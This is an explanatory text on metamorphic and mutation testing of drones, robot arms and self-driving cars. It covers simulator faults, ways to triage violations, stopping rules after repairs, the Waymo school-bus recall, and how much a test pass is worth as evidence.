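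At the strict tolerance, 51% of the follow-up tests flagged as violations also failed the task, only slightly more than the 46% failure rate across all follow-up tests. At the loose tolerance, the figure was 62%, so a large deviation is a better sign of a failed task than a small one. Valle and colleagues consider the medium tolerance the best compromise, but the right choice depends on the job. A gap of 15 centimetres may not matter when a robot is picking up an apple from an empty table, but it could when there is a glass next to the apple.

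Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half caught by the task check and half by the relations, to see what kinds of failure each method found. The task check mainly caught unfinished tasks and steps in the wrong order. The relations more often caught roundabout paths, unsteady movements and collisions. They can therefore catch failures that the task check misses, since a robot that knocked something over on its way to the apple could pass the task check as long as it picked up the apple.

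The relations themselves may cause some violations. At the loose tolerance, adding an object produced the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The researchers placed the new object 10 centimetres from the target, and a good robot might well move its gripper differently to avoid something that close.

### A tolerance widened after a violation

Adigun and colleagues had to loosen two of their relations for drones, including the one about avoidance manoeuvres described earlier. Under the looser version, a drone passed after making 12 manoeuvres on the way out and 6 on the way back.

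Those were roughly the most common counts over 15 runs. Comparing the outward flights as a group with the return flights would have shown that the difference was consistent and needed an explanation, without assuming that a correct drone must make the same number of manoeuvres in each direction.

Another relation involved two drones flying separate routes with no obstacles and then returning. Neither should make an avoidance manoeuvre, and each drone's outward and return flights should match to within one metre in distance and three seconds in time. The relation held almost every time, but on one run a drone was slow to register that it had reached a waypoint, and its outward and return times differed by about seven seconds. The researchers attributed the delay to overload, widened the time tolerance to ten seconds and saw no more violations.

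The explanation is plausible, but the new tolerance would also pass a drone that regularly took seven seconds to notice a waypoint. Ten seconds is about a tenth of a 100-metre flight at one metre per second. It would have been better to keep the three-second tolerance, record the violation and repeat the flight while monitoring the computer's load.

The researchers had also measured time by a real clock. Osikowicz and colleagues point out that a slow computer may need ten seconds to simulate one second of driving. If an overloaded computer only slowed the simulation down, measuring simulated time instead would have removed the difference without changing the tolerance.

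A third test shows that the choice of runs to compare also matters. Two drones started from different points and headed for the same target while avoiding each other. On one run they kept dodging in the same direction and moved away from the target, so the flight took more than 13 minutes instead of the usual one to three. The two drones' times were similar to each other on every run, so this flight would have satisfied a relation that required only that similarity. Comparing it with an earlier run would have exposed the delay.

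The researchers could trace some problems to the drone with more confidence. One was the fault described earlier that made a drone land far from its waypoints. Changing the rate of the control loop made the fault less frequent, and a change to the drone's code then removed it, so the cause was probably in the drone's software and not in the simulator or the relation. On two other occasions, a drone touched a fire engine because its flat, horizontal sensor had missed part of the vehicle, which no change to the tolerance could have fixed.

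### Faults in the simulator

Simulators also contain faults. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which introduced a method for finding driving failures, reports 34 underlying faults, of which 31 were in the two driving systems under test and 3 were in the simulator, CARLA. The researchers identified the causes by replaying recordings of the runs and examining the critical moments.

Some simulator faults make a failed test look like a pass. *ICSFuzz* (2024) describes a search for collisions that the CARLA simulator fails to register, and CARLA's developer confirmed every case the search found. A tester who relies only on the simulator's collision report will miss these failures, so it is safer to also calculate the distance between the vehicles from their recorded shapes and positions.

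In *Validating Autonomous Driving*, Zhang (2025) used metamorphic relations to test an automatic parking function together with the Chinese carmaker NIO's simulator. The tests revealed 28 defects, all of them in the simulator. Other methods had found only three of the 28. In one test, a wall eight metres long and ten centimetres thick stood at an angle behind a parking space. The simulator turned it into a solid block that jutted into the space, and the car made an emergency stop. Someone who saw only the car's behaviour would probably have blamed the parking software.

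The parking software may still have had faults. Zhang notes that its developers prioritized problems found on real roads, and that earlier false alarms may have reduced their confidence in the simulator. They may therefore have paid less attention to violations that pointed to faults in their own software.

Zhang then tested CARLA and found four more defects. One was in a check meant to detect whether a car had exceeded a maximum speed. The check compared the limit with the car's current speed instead of its highest speed, so a car that broke the limit and then slowed down passed. Another appeared when Zhang ran a scene repeatedly. On some runs a cyclist set off a second or two late, and the car hit the cyclist. The car might have failed to respond properly to the delay, but a run with the delay was not the same test as a run without it.

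A second simulator can help identify failures caused by the quirks of the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test on several simulators and prioritizing results on which they agree. This should filter out many of those failures. It could also give low priority to a real failure that only the most detailed simulator can reproduce, so testers should investigate serious disagreements instead of discarding them.

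### An order for sorting violations

Zhang treats each new relation as a hypothesis. When a relation is violated, the tester first consults the specification or colleagues to check whether the relation itself is wrong. The tester asks whether the fault is in the simulator or the system only if the relation is correct. Of the 36 relations Zhang tried at NIO, five remained hypotheses. The other 31 were accepted, and 12 of those were violated.

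It makes sense to check for chance and for mistakes in the transformation even earlier, because both checks are cheap:

1. **Chance.** Run the source and follow-up tests again, about ten times each if the outcome varies. If the difference disappears and nothing dangerous happened, it was probably chance.
2. **The transformation.** Inspect both scenes as the simulator actually built them, including the wind, the light and the starting speeds. Reversing the transformation should give back the original scene.
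3. **The relation.** Ask whether a correct system could have produced both outcomes. If it could, the relation needs a missing precondition or a weaker comparison.
4. **The simulator.** Replay the recording and compare the true positions of objects with what the sensors and automatic checks reported. If possible, run the test in another simulator.
5. **The system.** Look for the decision that caused the difference, change the responsible code or component, and see whether the failure stops.

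The order is meant to save time, since there is little point in spending a day on the drone's code if the wall was in the wrong place. But finding one cause does not rule out another. In the 2017 drone study, the transformation mistakenly left the sun unrotated, but the drone's trouble with shadows was still a real weakness. Likewise, an intermittent crash may depend on chance and still come from a software fault.

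Because the system is the last explanation to be checked, a team in a hurry may be tempted to stop at a more convenient one. To prevent this, the tester can require evidence for every dismissal. "The computer was overloaded" should come with a record of the load, and "the relation was too strict" with an example of acceptable behaviour that breaks it. Zhang recommends keeping an unconfirmed violation listed as a potential flaw until somebody reproduces it thoroughly or the developers reject it.

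## Fixing a corner case and testing again

After tracing a violation to the system under test, engineers change the system and run the failing pair again. A pass on that pair alone is weak evidence that they have fixed the fault. For example, the invented drone program divides a wall's north-south extent by its east-west extent, so it fails when the wall runs exactly north to south. An engineer could add a line that turns any such wall by one degree before the calculation. The failing pair would then pass, but the drone would still hit a wall whose east-west extent came out slightly above zero because of rounding.

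### What "resolved" has to mean

A corner case is resolved, in a sense that can count as evidence, if it meets five conditions:

1. The engineers know the cause, and can bring the failure back by undoing the repair.
2. The repair removes that cause, and doesn't just deal with the situation that exposed it.
3. The pair that failed now passes, repeatedly if its outcome varies between runs.
4. Fresh variants of the pair also pass, including ones the engineers never saw while making the repair.
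5. The rest of the suite still passes.

The cause of a failure may not lie in a single component. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of a car whose perception software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow because of glare, and whose planning software drives through shadows. Engineers could retrain the perception software on scenes with glare, but it will still make some errors. Shin suggests also passing its uncertainty on to the planner, so that the car slows down when that uncertainty is high. This would help with other misclassified objects too, but not when the perception software reports high confidence in a wrong classification.

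The third condition matters most for intermittent failures. If a drone used to crash in a quarter of its flights through a scene, the tester should require eleven flights in a row without a crash, because an unrepaired drone would do that less than 5% of the time.

Running the fresh variants on the unrepaired version of the drone as well helps with the fourth condition. If the old version fails half of them, ten straight passes by the new one are strong evidence that the repair helped, since the old version would pass ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the old version fails only one variant in twenty, it would pass ten in a row 60% of the time, so the tester needs harder variants or many more of them.

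The last condition guards against repairs that break something else. Yousefizadeh and colleagues warn that a single update to an autonomous system can affect hundreds of interconnected components and undermine behaviour that testers have already checked.

### Repairing, retraining and loosening

Engineers can make a failing pair pass by repairing the system, retraining it on the cases it failed, or loosening the relation or the tolerance.

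A fix justifies the most confidence when it corrects a known cause. An engineer who replaces the faulty division with a calculation that works in every direction can explain why the system should now handle all walls safely, and can then test that explanation on the fresh variants.

Retraining, which the Apollo team suggested after the lidar test, often comes without such an explanation. It adjusts many values in a neural network at once, and the network may learn the examples without learning what they have in common. Suppose a tester has 40 scenes in which a low sun makes the drone miss its pad. If the engineers retrain on all 40 and the drone then passes all 40, nobody knows whether it can land in a low sun or only in those scenes. A better test is to give the engineers 20 scenes and hold back the other 20. If the retrained drone passes all 20 it has seen but only 12 of the others, it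 still fails about 40% of such landings.

The tester can use the held-back scenes for this purpose only once or twice. If the engineers look at the eight failures and retrain again, those scenes become part of the repair, and the tester needs new ones. The same is true of a repair to ordinary code, because an engineer can adjust a threshold until every known scene passes.

Loosening a relation doesn't change the system. It is the right response when a correct system could have broken the relation, and it can then restore the confidence lost because of the false alarm, but not raise it further. Without that justification, as when researchers widened the drone tolerance to ten seconds, loosening makes every later pass weaker evidence, because the suite can now detect fewer faults.

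### What a found fault implies about the others

Finding and removing a fault leaves one fewer in the system. But finding it is also evidence of how many there were to begin with, and may suggest the system is in a worse state than anyone thought.

This example, with invented numbers, shows that either effect can outweigh the other. A drone has either zero, one or four serious faults. A test suite has a 50% chance of detecting each fault, independently of the others, and it finds exactly one. If the drone had one fault, the chance of finding exactly one was 1/2. If it had four, the chance was 4 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/4.

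The engineers responsible for drone A thought it was probably free of faults, but saw some risk that the whole design was poor. Those responsible for drone B had just rewritten its landing code and expected to find one mistake there. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of the result, then scaling the products to add up to 100%, gives:

| Faults at the start | Drone A before | Drone A after | Drone B before | Drone B after |
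|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| One | 10% | 50% | 60% | 92% |
| Four | 20% | 50% | 10% | 8% |

The engineers now remove the fault they found. If it was the only serious fault, the drone now has none. Their confidence that the drone has no serious faults therefore falls from 70% to 50% for drone A and rises from 30% to 92% for drone B. These figures assume a perfect repair. If one repair in ten introduces a new fault, they become 45% for drone A and 83% for drone B.

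Further testing can restore the lost confidence. Suppose drone A now passes a second, different suite that is as good at detecting faults as the first. If three faults remain, the chance that this suite misses all of them is only 1/8, so confidence rises to 89%. Had the drone passed both suites without any repair, confidence would have been 96%. Rerunning the first suite would add much less confidence, because it may miss the same faults again.

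Nobody knows the initial probabilities this precisely, but engineers can still ask which drone theirs resembles. Finding a mistake in new code that they already suspected is mostly good news, but finding one in old code that several teams had reviewed is a reason to look for more.

### Stopping rules after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out how much testing a system needs after a failure and a repair. The problem arose with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which was required to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (situations that call for a shutdown). A simulator could produce demands in the same proportions as real use. If the software handled 4,602 of these in a row without failing, the usual calculation would give 99% confidence that it met the requirement.

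If the software fails during the test, the engineers have to remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,602 successes. This rule gives no credit for the successes before the failure, which makes it seem strict, but it also ignores the failure itself. Software that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of passing each test. Even if every repair achieved nothing, its makers could keep retesting it until it passed, which would take about 100 attempts on average.

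Littlewood and Wright instead count everything since testing began. They start by treating every value of p, the probability of failure on a demand, as equally likely. After j failures in N demands, the weight on each value of p is proportional to

pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ.

Testing stops when at least 99% of the total weight lies below p = 0.001. Since the formula contains only the number of failures and the number of demands, it doesn't matter when the failures happened, and a regulator can calculate the required totals in advance. They are in the second column below:

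| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Total demands for 99% confidence in no failure in the next 46 | Total demands for 82% confidence in no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software needs 6,635 − 1,000 = 5,635 further successes, about 1,000 more than the original test required. At two minutes a run, that is nearly eight days of simulation. A failure on the first demand would require 6,634 further successes, while a failure on the last of the 4,602 would require only 2,033, because the 4,601 successes before it still count.

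The last two columns use a different kind of requirement, which Littlewood and Wright prefer for safety-critical systems. It is based on the probability that the system will get through a certain number of future demands without failing. The first kind requires 99% confidence that p is below 0.001, which leaves a 1% chance that p is higher, possibly much higher, and it doesn't account for how much. All three requirements call for 4,602 successes if there are no failures, but the second kind requires a much longer test after a failure. Even when the failure comes on the last demand, the repaired software needs at least 4,627 further successes, so the next test is always longer than the original.

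The rules assume a random order, so a tester who groups the runs, for example by flying all the crosswind scenes first, can't stop at the first failure. Littlewood and Wright solve this by completing all 4,602 runs before using the same totals. Under the first rule, one failure in the batch requires another 2,033 runs.

Littlewood and Wright's model assumes that p stays the same throughout, so it doesn't count removing a fault as an improvement. They defend this by arguing that some faults contribute very little to a system's failures, and that nobody can say in advance how much a particular fault contributed. The engineers of drone B would find this too pessimistic. But the model also ignores the possibility that a repair makes the software much worse, which Littlewood and Wright acknowledge as a weakness.

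The numbers don't apply directly to most metamorphic suites, because the reactor test used demands that matched real use, and everyone accepted that the testers could judge each outcome correctly. The 360 invented drone flights come from only five formations, and a pair of flights can pass even when both are wrong. The general lesson still applies, so a drone that has needed three rounds of repairs should have to pass more new tests than one that passed the first time.

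### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. The cars often slowed or stopped properly, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature kept its cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on. This is the kind of interaction Shin means, since the older feature caused no such problem until the predictions changed. Running the same school-bus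 scenes on the old and new releases might have exposed the problem.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. After validation that the company called successful, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the fault. It filed a formal recall in December, after the update was complete.

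On this account, Waymo had found the cause and fixed it. The recall report does not describe the validation, so outsiders can't tell how many new variants the cars had to pass. Later evidence came mostly from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas.

The Austin school district counted 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

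Later violations are harder to explain away. On 19 December, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. Education Week (2026) reported this case and a total of 23 violations in Austin by late January. That is four more in about nine weeks, perhaps six of them school weeks. At the earlier rate, we would expect nine, and four or fewer would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. The repair therefore probably reduced violations in Austin, but it did not end them.

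One of the January cases had a different immediate cause. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account. On 12 January in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

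This could have happened even if the November repair worked perfectly. If the system under test is only the software that decides when to get out of the way, the case is not evidence against the repair. If it is the whole taxi service, including the people who answer the car's questions, the corner case was still unresolved. The fact that the car had to ask also suggests that it had trouble recognising the bus's signals, which is another possible cause.

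Waymo and its critics disagreed about whether its fixes had worked. When it announced the recall, Waymo said that the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). The district had asked it to stop operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times, but Waymo declined (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That month it tested its cars with Austin school buses, but violations continued afterwards (The Daily Perspective, *When Training Fails*, 2026). In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman counts at least two failed attempts at a fix and accuses the company of caring more about expansion than about children's safety.

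Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to Education Week. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. These figures help in judging how dangerous Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers, but not whether the repair worked.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

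That is compatible with a large improvement. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the time since then includes roughly 36 school weeks. If the inquiry covers that whole period, the weekly rate could have fallen by 70% and most of the incidents would still have come after the update. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rate. Opening a recall query also does not mean that NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

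Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny (2026) quotes the statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* but could not check it. If true, it is encouraging, since Austin alone had recorded four violations in two winter months. But a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, and the lack of citations doesn't show what caused the incidents after the first repair.

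On 30 November 2026, Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* on recalls covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This fault may be unrelated to the school-bus fault, but in both, a car moves off before it should. After the first repair, a tester could have tried new variants in which the car must still stay stopped, but the signal comes from a police officer or a road worker with a sign instead of a school bus.

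## When a pass is evidence that the system works

Suppose the engineers repair the drone, rerun the whole suite and find no violations. How much more confident they should be depends on how likely the suite was to detect a fault if one remained. If a faulty drone would almost certainly have failed, the pass is strong evidence that the fault is absent. But the engineers have learned very little if a faulty drone would probably have passed anyway, however many flights they ran.

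### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 3 to 1 means a probability of 75%. For the claim that the drone has no fault of a certain kind, the rule is

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass | no fault) / P(pass | fault).

P(pass | fault) is the chance that the suite passes even though the fault is there. The detection probability d is the chance that it fails in that case, so P(pass | fault) = 1 − d. If a faultless drone always passes, a pass multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − d):

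| Detection probability | Odds multiplied by | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | Confidence after a pass, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% | 82% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% | 98% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% | 99.8% |

The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if more tests make the suite more likely to catch the fault.

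A test suite is more likely to catch some kinds of fault than others. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the drone has no serious fault, a 30% chance that it mishandles some compass direction, and a 10% chance that it always flies too close to walls. A suite of rotated scenes has a 90% chance of catching the direction fault and no chance of catching the other. After a pass, the three possibilities are in the ratio 60 : 3 : 10, so confidence that the drone has no serious fault rises from 60% to 82%. More rotated scenes could raise it to at most 60/70, or 86%. The probability that the drone flies too close to walls also rises, from 10% to 14%, because the pass is evidence against the direction fault but not against this one.

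Confidence after a test can also be high merely because it was high before. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) work through an example with invented probabilities in which a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time, largely because the test oracle may be wrong. On these assumptions, confidence that the system is correct is already about 98.5% before testing. A pass raises it to 99.5%, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.

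They then require the specification to be easy to test, which makes a sound oracle more likely. An incorrect system now passes 13% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds that the system is correct by about 7.5. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking the logarithm of this factor, known as Good's measure, before accepting a piece of evidence. A measure of zero means the evidence doesn't change the odds.

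### Severe tests

Two engineers who start with different probabilities will end with different ones, and a regulator may not want to rely on either. Another tradition uses no starting probability, only how hard the test was to pass. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim gains standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that Popper never worked this idea out adequately, and states it in terms of a test's error rates. A claim passes a severe test only if the data agree with it and there was a high probability that it would not have passed so well if it were false. For the claim that the drone has no direction fault, this probability is the suite's detection probability, which is 90% whatever the engineer believed beforehand. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same principle to predictive algorithms,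 with a test designed so that an algorithm lacking the required property will very probably fail.

Mayo criticises statisticians who rely only on the ratio in Bayes' rule, and both of her main objections apply to testing. One is that the ratio may compare only two possibilities when there are many. Seeing a single white swan decisively favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly, one flight without a crash decisively favours "this drone is safe" over "this drone always crashes", but it is almost no evidence against "this drone crashes once in a hundred flights".

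Her other objection is that the ratio can leave out how the tester got the result. If a tester sees several violations and widens the tolerance until every pair passes, the suite is bound to pass whatever the drone is like, so passing it is not a severe test. A ratio calculated as if the tester had fixed the tolerance in advance would greatly overstate the evidence.

A Bayesian can reply that the evidence in this case is "the tester found a tolerance that every pair satisfied", rather than "every pair passed". That would have happened with or without a fault, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This reply works only if the tester reports the change of tolerance. A tester following either school of statistics needs an honest estimate of how likely a faulty system was to pass.

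### Why satisfied relations never prove correctness

A drone that never takes off passes every test that requires it to behave the same way after the scene changes. If the tester rotates the scene, the drone's path is a single point that rotates with it, and its flight time is zero in both runs. Similarly, a car that never moves passes a test that requires it to go no faster in thick fog than in thin fog, and an obstacle detector that never reports anything passes a test that requires it not to lose obstacles when the tester adds noise.

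*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) describes a weak form of Mayo's requirement, under which a test does not support a claim if the claim would probably have passed even if it were false. This applies here because the claim would certainly have passed even if it were false.

Nobody would ship a drone that stays on the ground, and an ordinary check that it reaches the pad would catch it. So would a relation that requires a change, such as the rule that a robot's path must shift by at least a certain amount when its target moves. But a system can also satisfy a whole set of relations while doing something that looks reasonable. Suppose a program for the sine function returns twice the right answer. For every x, it satisfies

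sin(π − x) = sin(x), sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x).

Testing the sine program on a million more inputs would not expose the fault, but checking a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, would. The drone that always flies 20 centimetres from the wall has the same kind of fault. It is therefore worth adding even a few tests with known answers to a metamorphic suite.

Satisfying better relations would still not prove the system correct. Even if only a correct system could satisfy them in every situation, the tester checks only finitely many situations, and the system could violate them in the next one.

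### What a pass was worth for the robot arms

To calculate how strongly a pass supports the system, testers need to know how often good and bad runs each satisfy the relation, but those who use metamorphic relations usually cannot tell good runs from bad. The study of language-directed robot arms is an exception, because Valle and colleagues also ran an ordinary task check on each of their 9,320 follow-up tests. The robots failed the task in 4,295 tests (46%) and succeeded in 5,025.

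At the medium tolerance, 4,810 follow-up tests satisfied the relation, but the robot had failed the task in 1,776 of them, or 37%. The other 3,034 were successes. A successful run therefore had a 3,034/5,025 = 60% chance of satisfying the relation, and a failed run had a 1,776/4,295 = 41% chance. Dividing one by the other shows that a pass was about 1.5 times as likely for a successful run as for a failed one. The same calculation for all three tolerances gives:

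| Tolerance | Follow-up tests that passed the relation | Share of these that failed the task | Chance of a pass if the run succeeded | Chance of a pass if the run failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1 m) | 2,138 | 30% | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Medium (0.2 m) | 4,810 | 37% | 60% | 41% | 1.5 |
| Loose (0.3 m) | 7,020 | 41% | 82% | 67% | 1.2 |

These results are weak. A tester who knew only the overall failure rate would put the chance that a run had failed at 46%, and learning that it had passed at the loose tolerance would lower that to 41%. A pass at the strict tolerance is stronger evidence that the run succeeded, but 70% of successful runs don't pass at that tolerance.

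The ratios may be somewhat too low because 1,864 of the follow-up tests used negated instructions, such as "don't pick the apple". The researchers don't say how the task check scored these runs. If it still looked for a lifted apple, it counted robots that obeyed as failures. The totals combine all five relations, so they can't be recalculated without the negated tests. If, for example, the check wrongly failed 500 of the 1,776 runs that passed the relation and failed the task at the medium tolerance, counting those 500 as successes would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 1.9.

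The task check also measures only one kind of success. The relations caught collisions and unsteady movements better than the check did, though Valle and colleagues' totals don't show by how much. Passing them may therefore be better evidence that the robot moved well than that it finished the job.

All these ratios measure how far a pass should raise confidence that the robot succeeded on that particular run. Many passes together can be strong evidence about the robot's overall quality, even if each is weak evidence about its own run. Suppose a faultless robot would satisfy the relation 60% of the time, the rate among the successful runs, while a robot of the quality tested here would satisfy it 52% of the time, the rate across all runs. One pass would favour the hypothesis that the robot is faultless by only 1.17 to 1, but twenty passes in twenty independent runs would favour it by 1.17²⁰,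 or about 23 to 1.

At this tolerance, however, even the faultless robot would almost never pass twenty tests in a row. The passes also have to be independent, and five follow-up tests made from the same source test are not independent of each other.

### Planting faults to measure detection

A drone maker can plant faults in its software and count how many its test suite finds, even though it has no check that settles whether each flight was good and no list of the faults the suite has missed. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the software, called mutants, each with a small deliberate fault, and the tester runs the suite on all of them. The suite "kills" a mutant when it detects the change, and the mutation score is the share of mutants it kills. According to *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025), the testing literature typically treats a score above 80%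 as good and one above 90% as exceptional.

*Targeting the Right Situations* (2026) describes mutation testing for drones, in which testers plant faults in the control software, including reversed logical conditions, changed arithmetic operators and greater sensitivity to sensor noise. Each faulty version runs as a separate program in a simulator. To save time, testers fly only the situations that a separate calculation rates as risky. The resulting score applies only to those situations, so the tests could miss a fault that appears only in calm weather.

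Suppose a tester makes 40 mutants of a drone's software, and five turn out to behave exactly like the original. These "equivalent" mutants contain no fault to detect, so the tester leaves them out. The suite kills 28 of the other 35, which is 80%, so a pass should multiply the odds by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With so few mutants, the true detection probability could easily be anywhere from 64% to 90%, which would put the multiplier anywhere from about 3 to 10. The suite may also detect some kinds of fault better than others. If it killed 19 of 20 direction faults but only 9 of 15 sensor faults, a pass is much stronger evidence against direction faults than against sensor faults.

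In ordinary mutation testing, a test kills a mutant if the mutant behaves differently from the original program. This rule would overstate how well a metamorphic suite detects faults. A mutant that never takes off differs from the original in every test, but it satisfies every relation that requires the same behaviour across related tests. In real use, the tester has no correct version to compare it with. The tester should therefore count a mutant as killed only if it violates a relation that the original satisfies. If flights vary by chance, the tester should run both versions several times.

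Many accidents involving driverless cars come from the way components interact, so Shin proposes planting faults in the messages that components send one another. For example, one mutant might delete the obstacle ahead from the perception software's messages between the second and third seconds of a drive. Shin takes the faults from a hazard analysis, a systematic study of how the system could become dangerous, so that they represent real threats rather than arbitrary changes.

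Driving software can often tolerate such a fault, so Shin distinguishes two degrees of detection. A test weakly kills a mutant if the steering or throttle changes, and strongly kills it if the car also breaks a safety rule that it would otherwise have kept. If no test even weakly kills a mutant, Shin would treat it as harmless and leave it out of the score. That seems risky, because a mutant that deletes cyclists from the messages will look harmless if the suite contains no cyclists, and leaving it out would raise the score despite that gap in the tests.

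A mutation score is a good estimate of the detection probability only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. Researchers have found support for this in conventional software, where tests that catch simple planted faults also tend to catch more complex real ones. Shin points out that nobody has established the same for driving systems, which also lack a comprehensive public catalogue of real faults for comparison. Shin's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

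Some real weaknesses would be hard to imitate by changing the code at random. The drone in the 2017 study had trouble with a shadow on its landing pad, and swapping a plus sign in the code is unlikely to reproduce that problem. A team can get more realistic mutants by undoing its past repairs one at a time, then check whether the current test suite catches each fault. These faults are real, but they are limited to the kinds that somebody managed to find.

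### Suites that can prove conformance

For some classes of fault, a tester can go beyond an estimate and prove that a test suite is complete, meaning that it would detect every fault in the class.

For example, suppose a lamp has one button, and each press should switch it on if it is off, and off if it is on. Assume that its electronics have at most m internal states, that the light depends only on the current state, and that a press in a given state always leads to the same next state. If the lamp starts off and responds correctly to m presses, it will always respond correctly. Counting the start, the tester has observed it m + 1 times, so at least one state must have occurred twice. After the second occurrence, the lamp can only repeat the states it has gone through since the first. Because the same state always shows the same light, its responses will repeat too, and the tester has already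 seen that they are correct.

If the tester assumes that the lamp has at most m = 10 internal states, ten presses prove that it works. The proof depends on that assumption. A lamp that fails on the 1,001st press must keep count of the presses, so it has more than 1,000 internal states, and ten presses would not reveal the fault.

In 1978, Tsun Chow published what is now called the W-method, for testing systems with many different inputs. The tester starts from a state machine that specifies the right response to every input in every state. The tests take the system through every transition, then apply further inputs to identify the state it has reached. If the system may have more states than the specification, the tests must also include every sequence of inputs up to a certain length between the transition and these further inputs. Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly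 the number of inputs. The invented drone's state machine has eight kinds of event, so allowing for three extra states would multiply the number of tests by about 8³ = 512.

Real faults can easily involve more than three extra states. The NASA component that failed to release file descriptors entered a new internal state each time it lost one, and it failed visibly only after losing a great many. A drone whose position estimate drifts has a practically unlimited number of states. The method also requires a full specification of correct responses, which most autonomous behaviour lacks. It is better suited to small, well-specified parts, such as the logic that switches a drone between approaching and avoiding.

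In the earlier example with three possibilities, passing a suite that was complete for direction faults would raise confidence to 86%, the most that any number of rotated scenes could achieve. The remaining 14% is the chance that the drone flies too close to walls, which is not a direction fault. Engineers can remove that doubt only with a different kind of test, or with a good reason to think such faults are absent.

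### A clean record that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that passing more tests can make a system look worse. In one of their examples, an expert is 99.6% confident that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

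The expert had expected the system to be good but not perfect. In the example, it would probably fail about once in 2,500 demands, so a working oracle should have reported around seven failures in 17,921 tests, and had less than a 1% chance of reporting none. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumption that a wrong oracle would pass every test. Seeing no failures therefore raised the expert's doubt about the oracle from 0.6% to 47%.

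This mattered more because a bad oracle was also evidence of a bad system. The developers and the testers had worked from the same specification, and the expert thought that if the oracle was wrong, the specification was probably wrong too. Doubt about the specification rose from 0.4% to 33%, and a system built to a wrong specification would be likely to fail on far more than 1 in 1,000 demands.

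Two favorable results can also justify less confidence together than one of them does alone. In another example, 10,006 tests without a failure raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%. Adding a successful formal verification, a mathematical check of the system against its specification, lowered it to 96.7%. The verification alone would have raised confidence from 80% to 96.6%.

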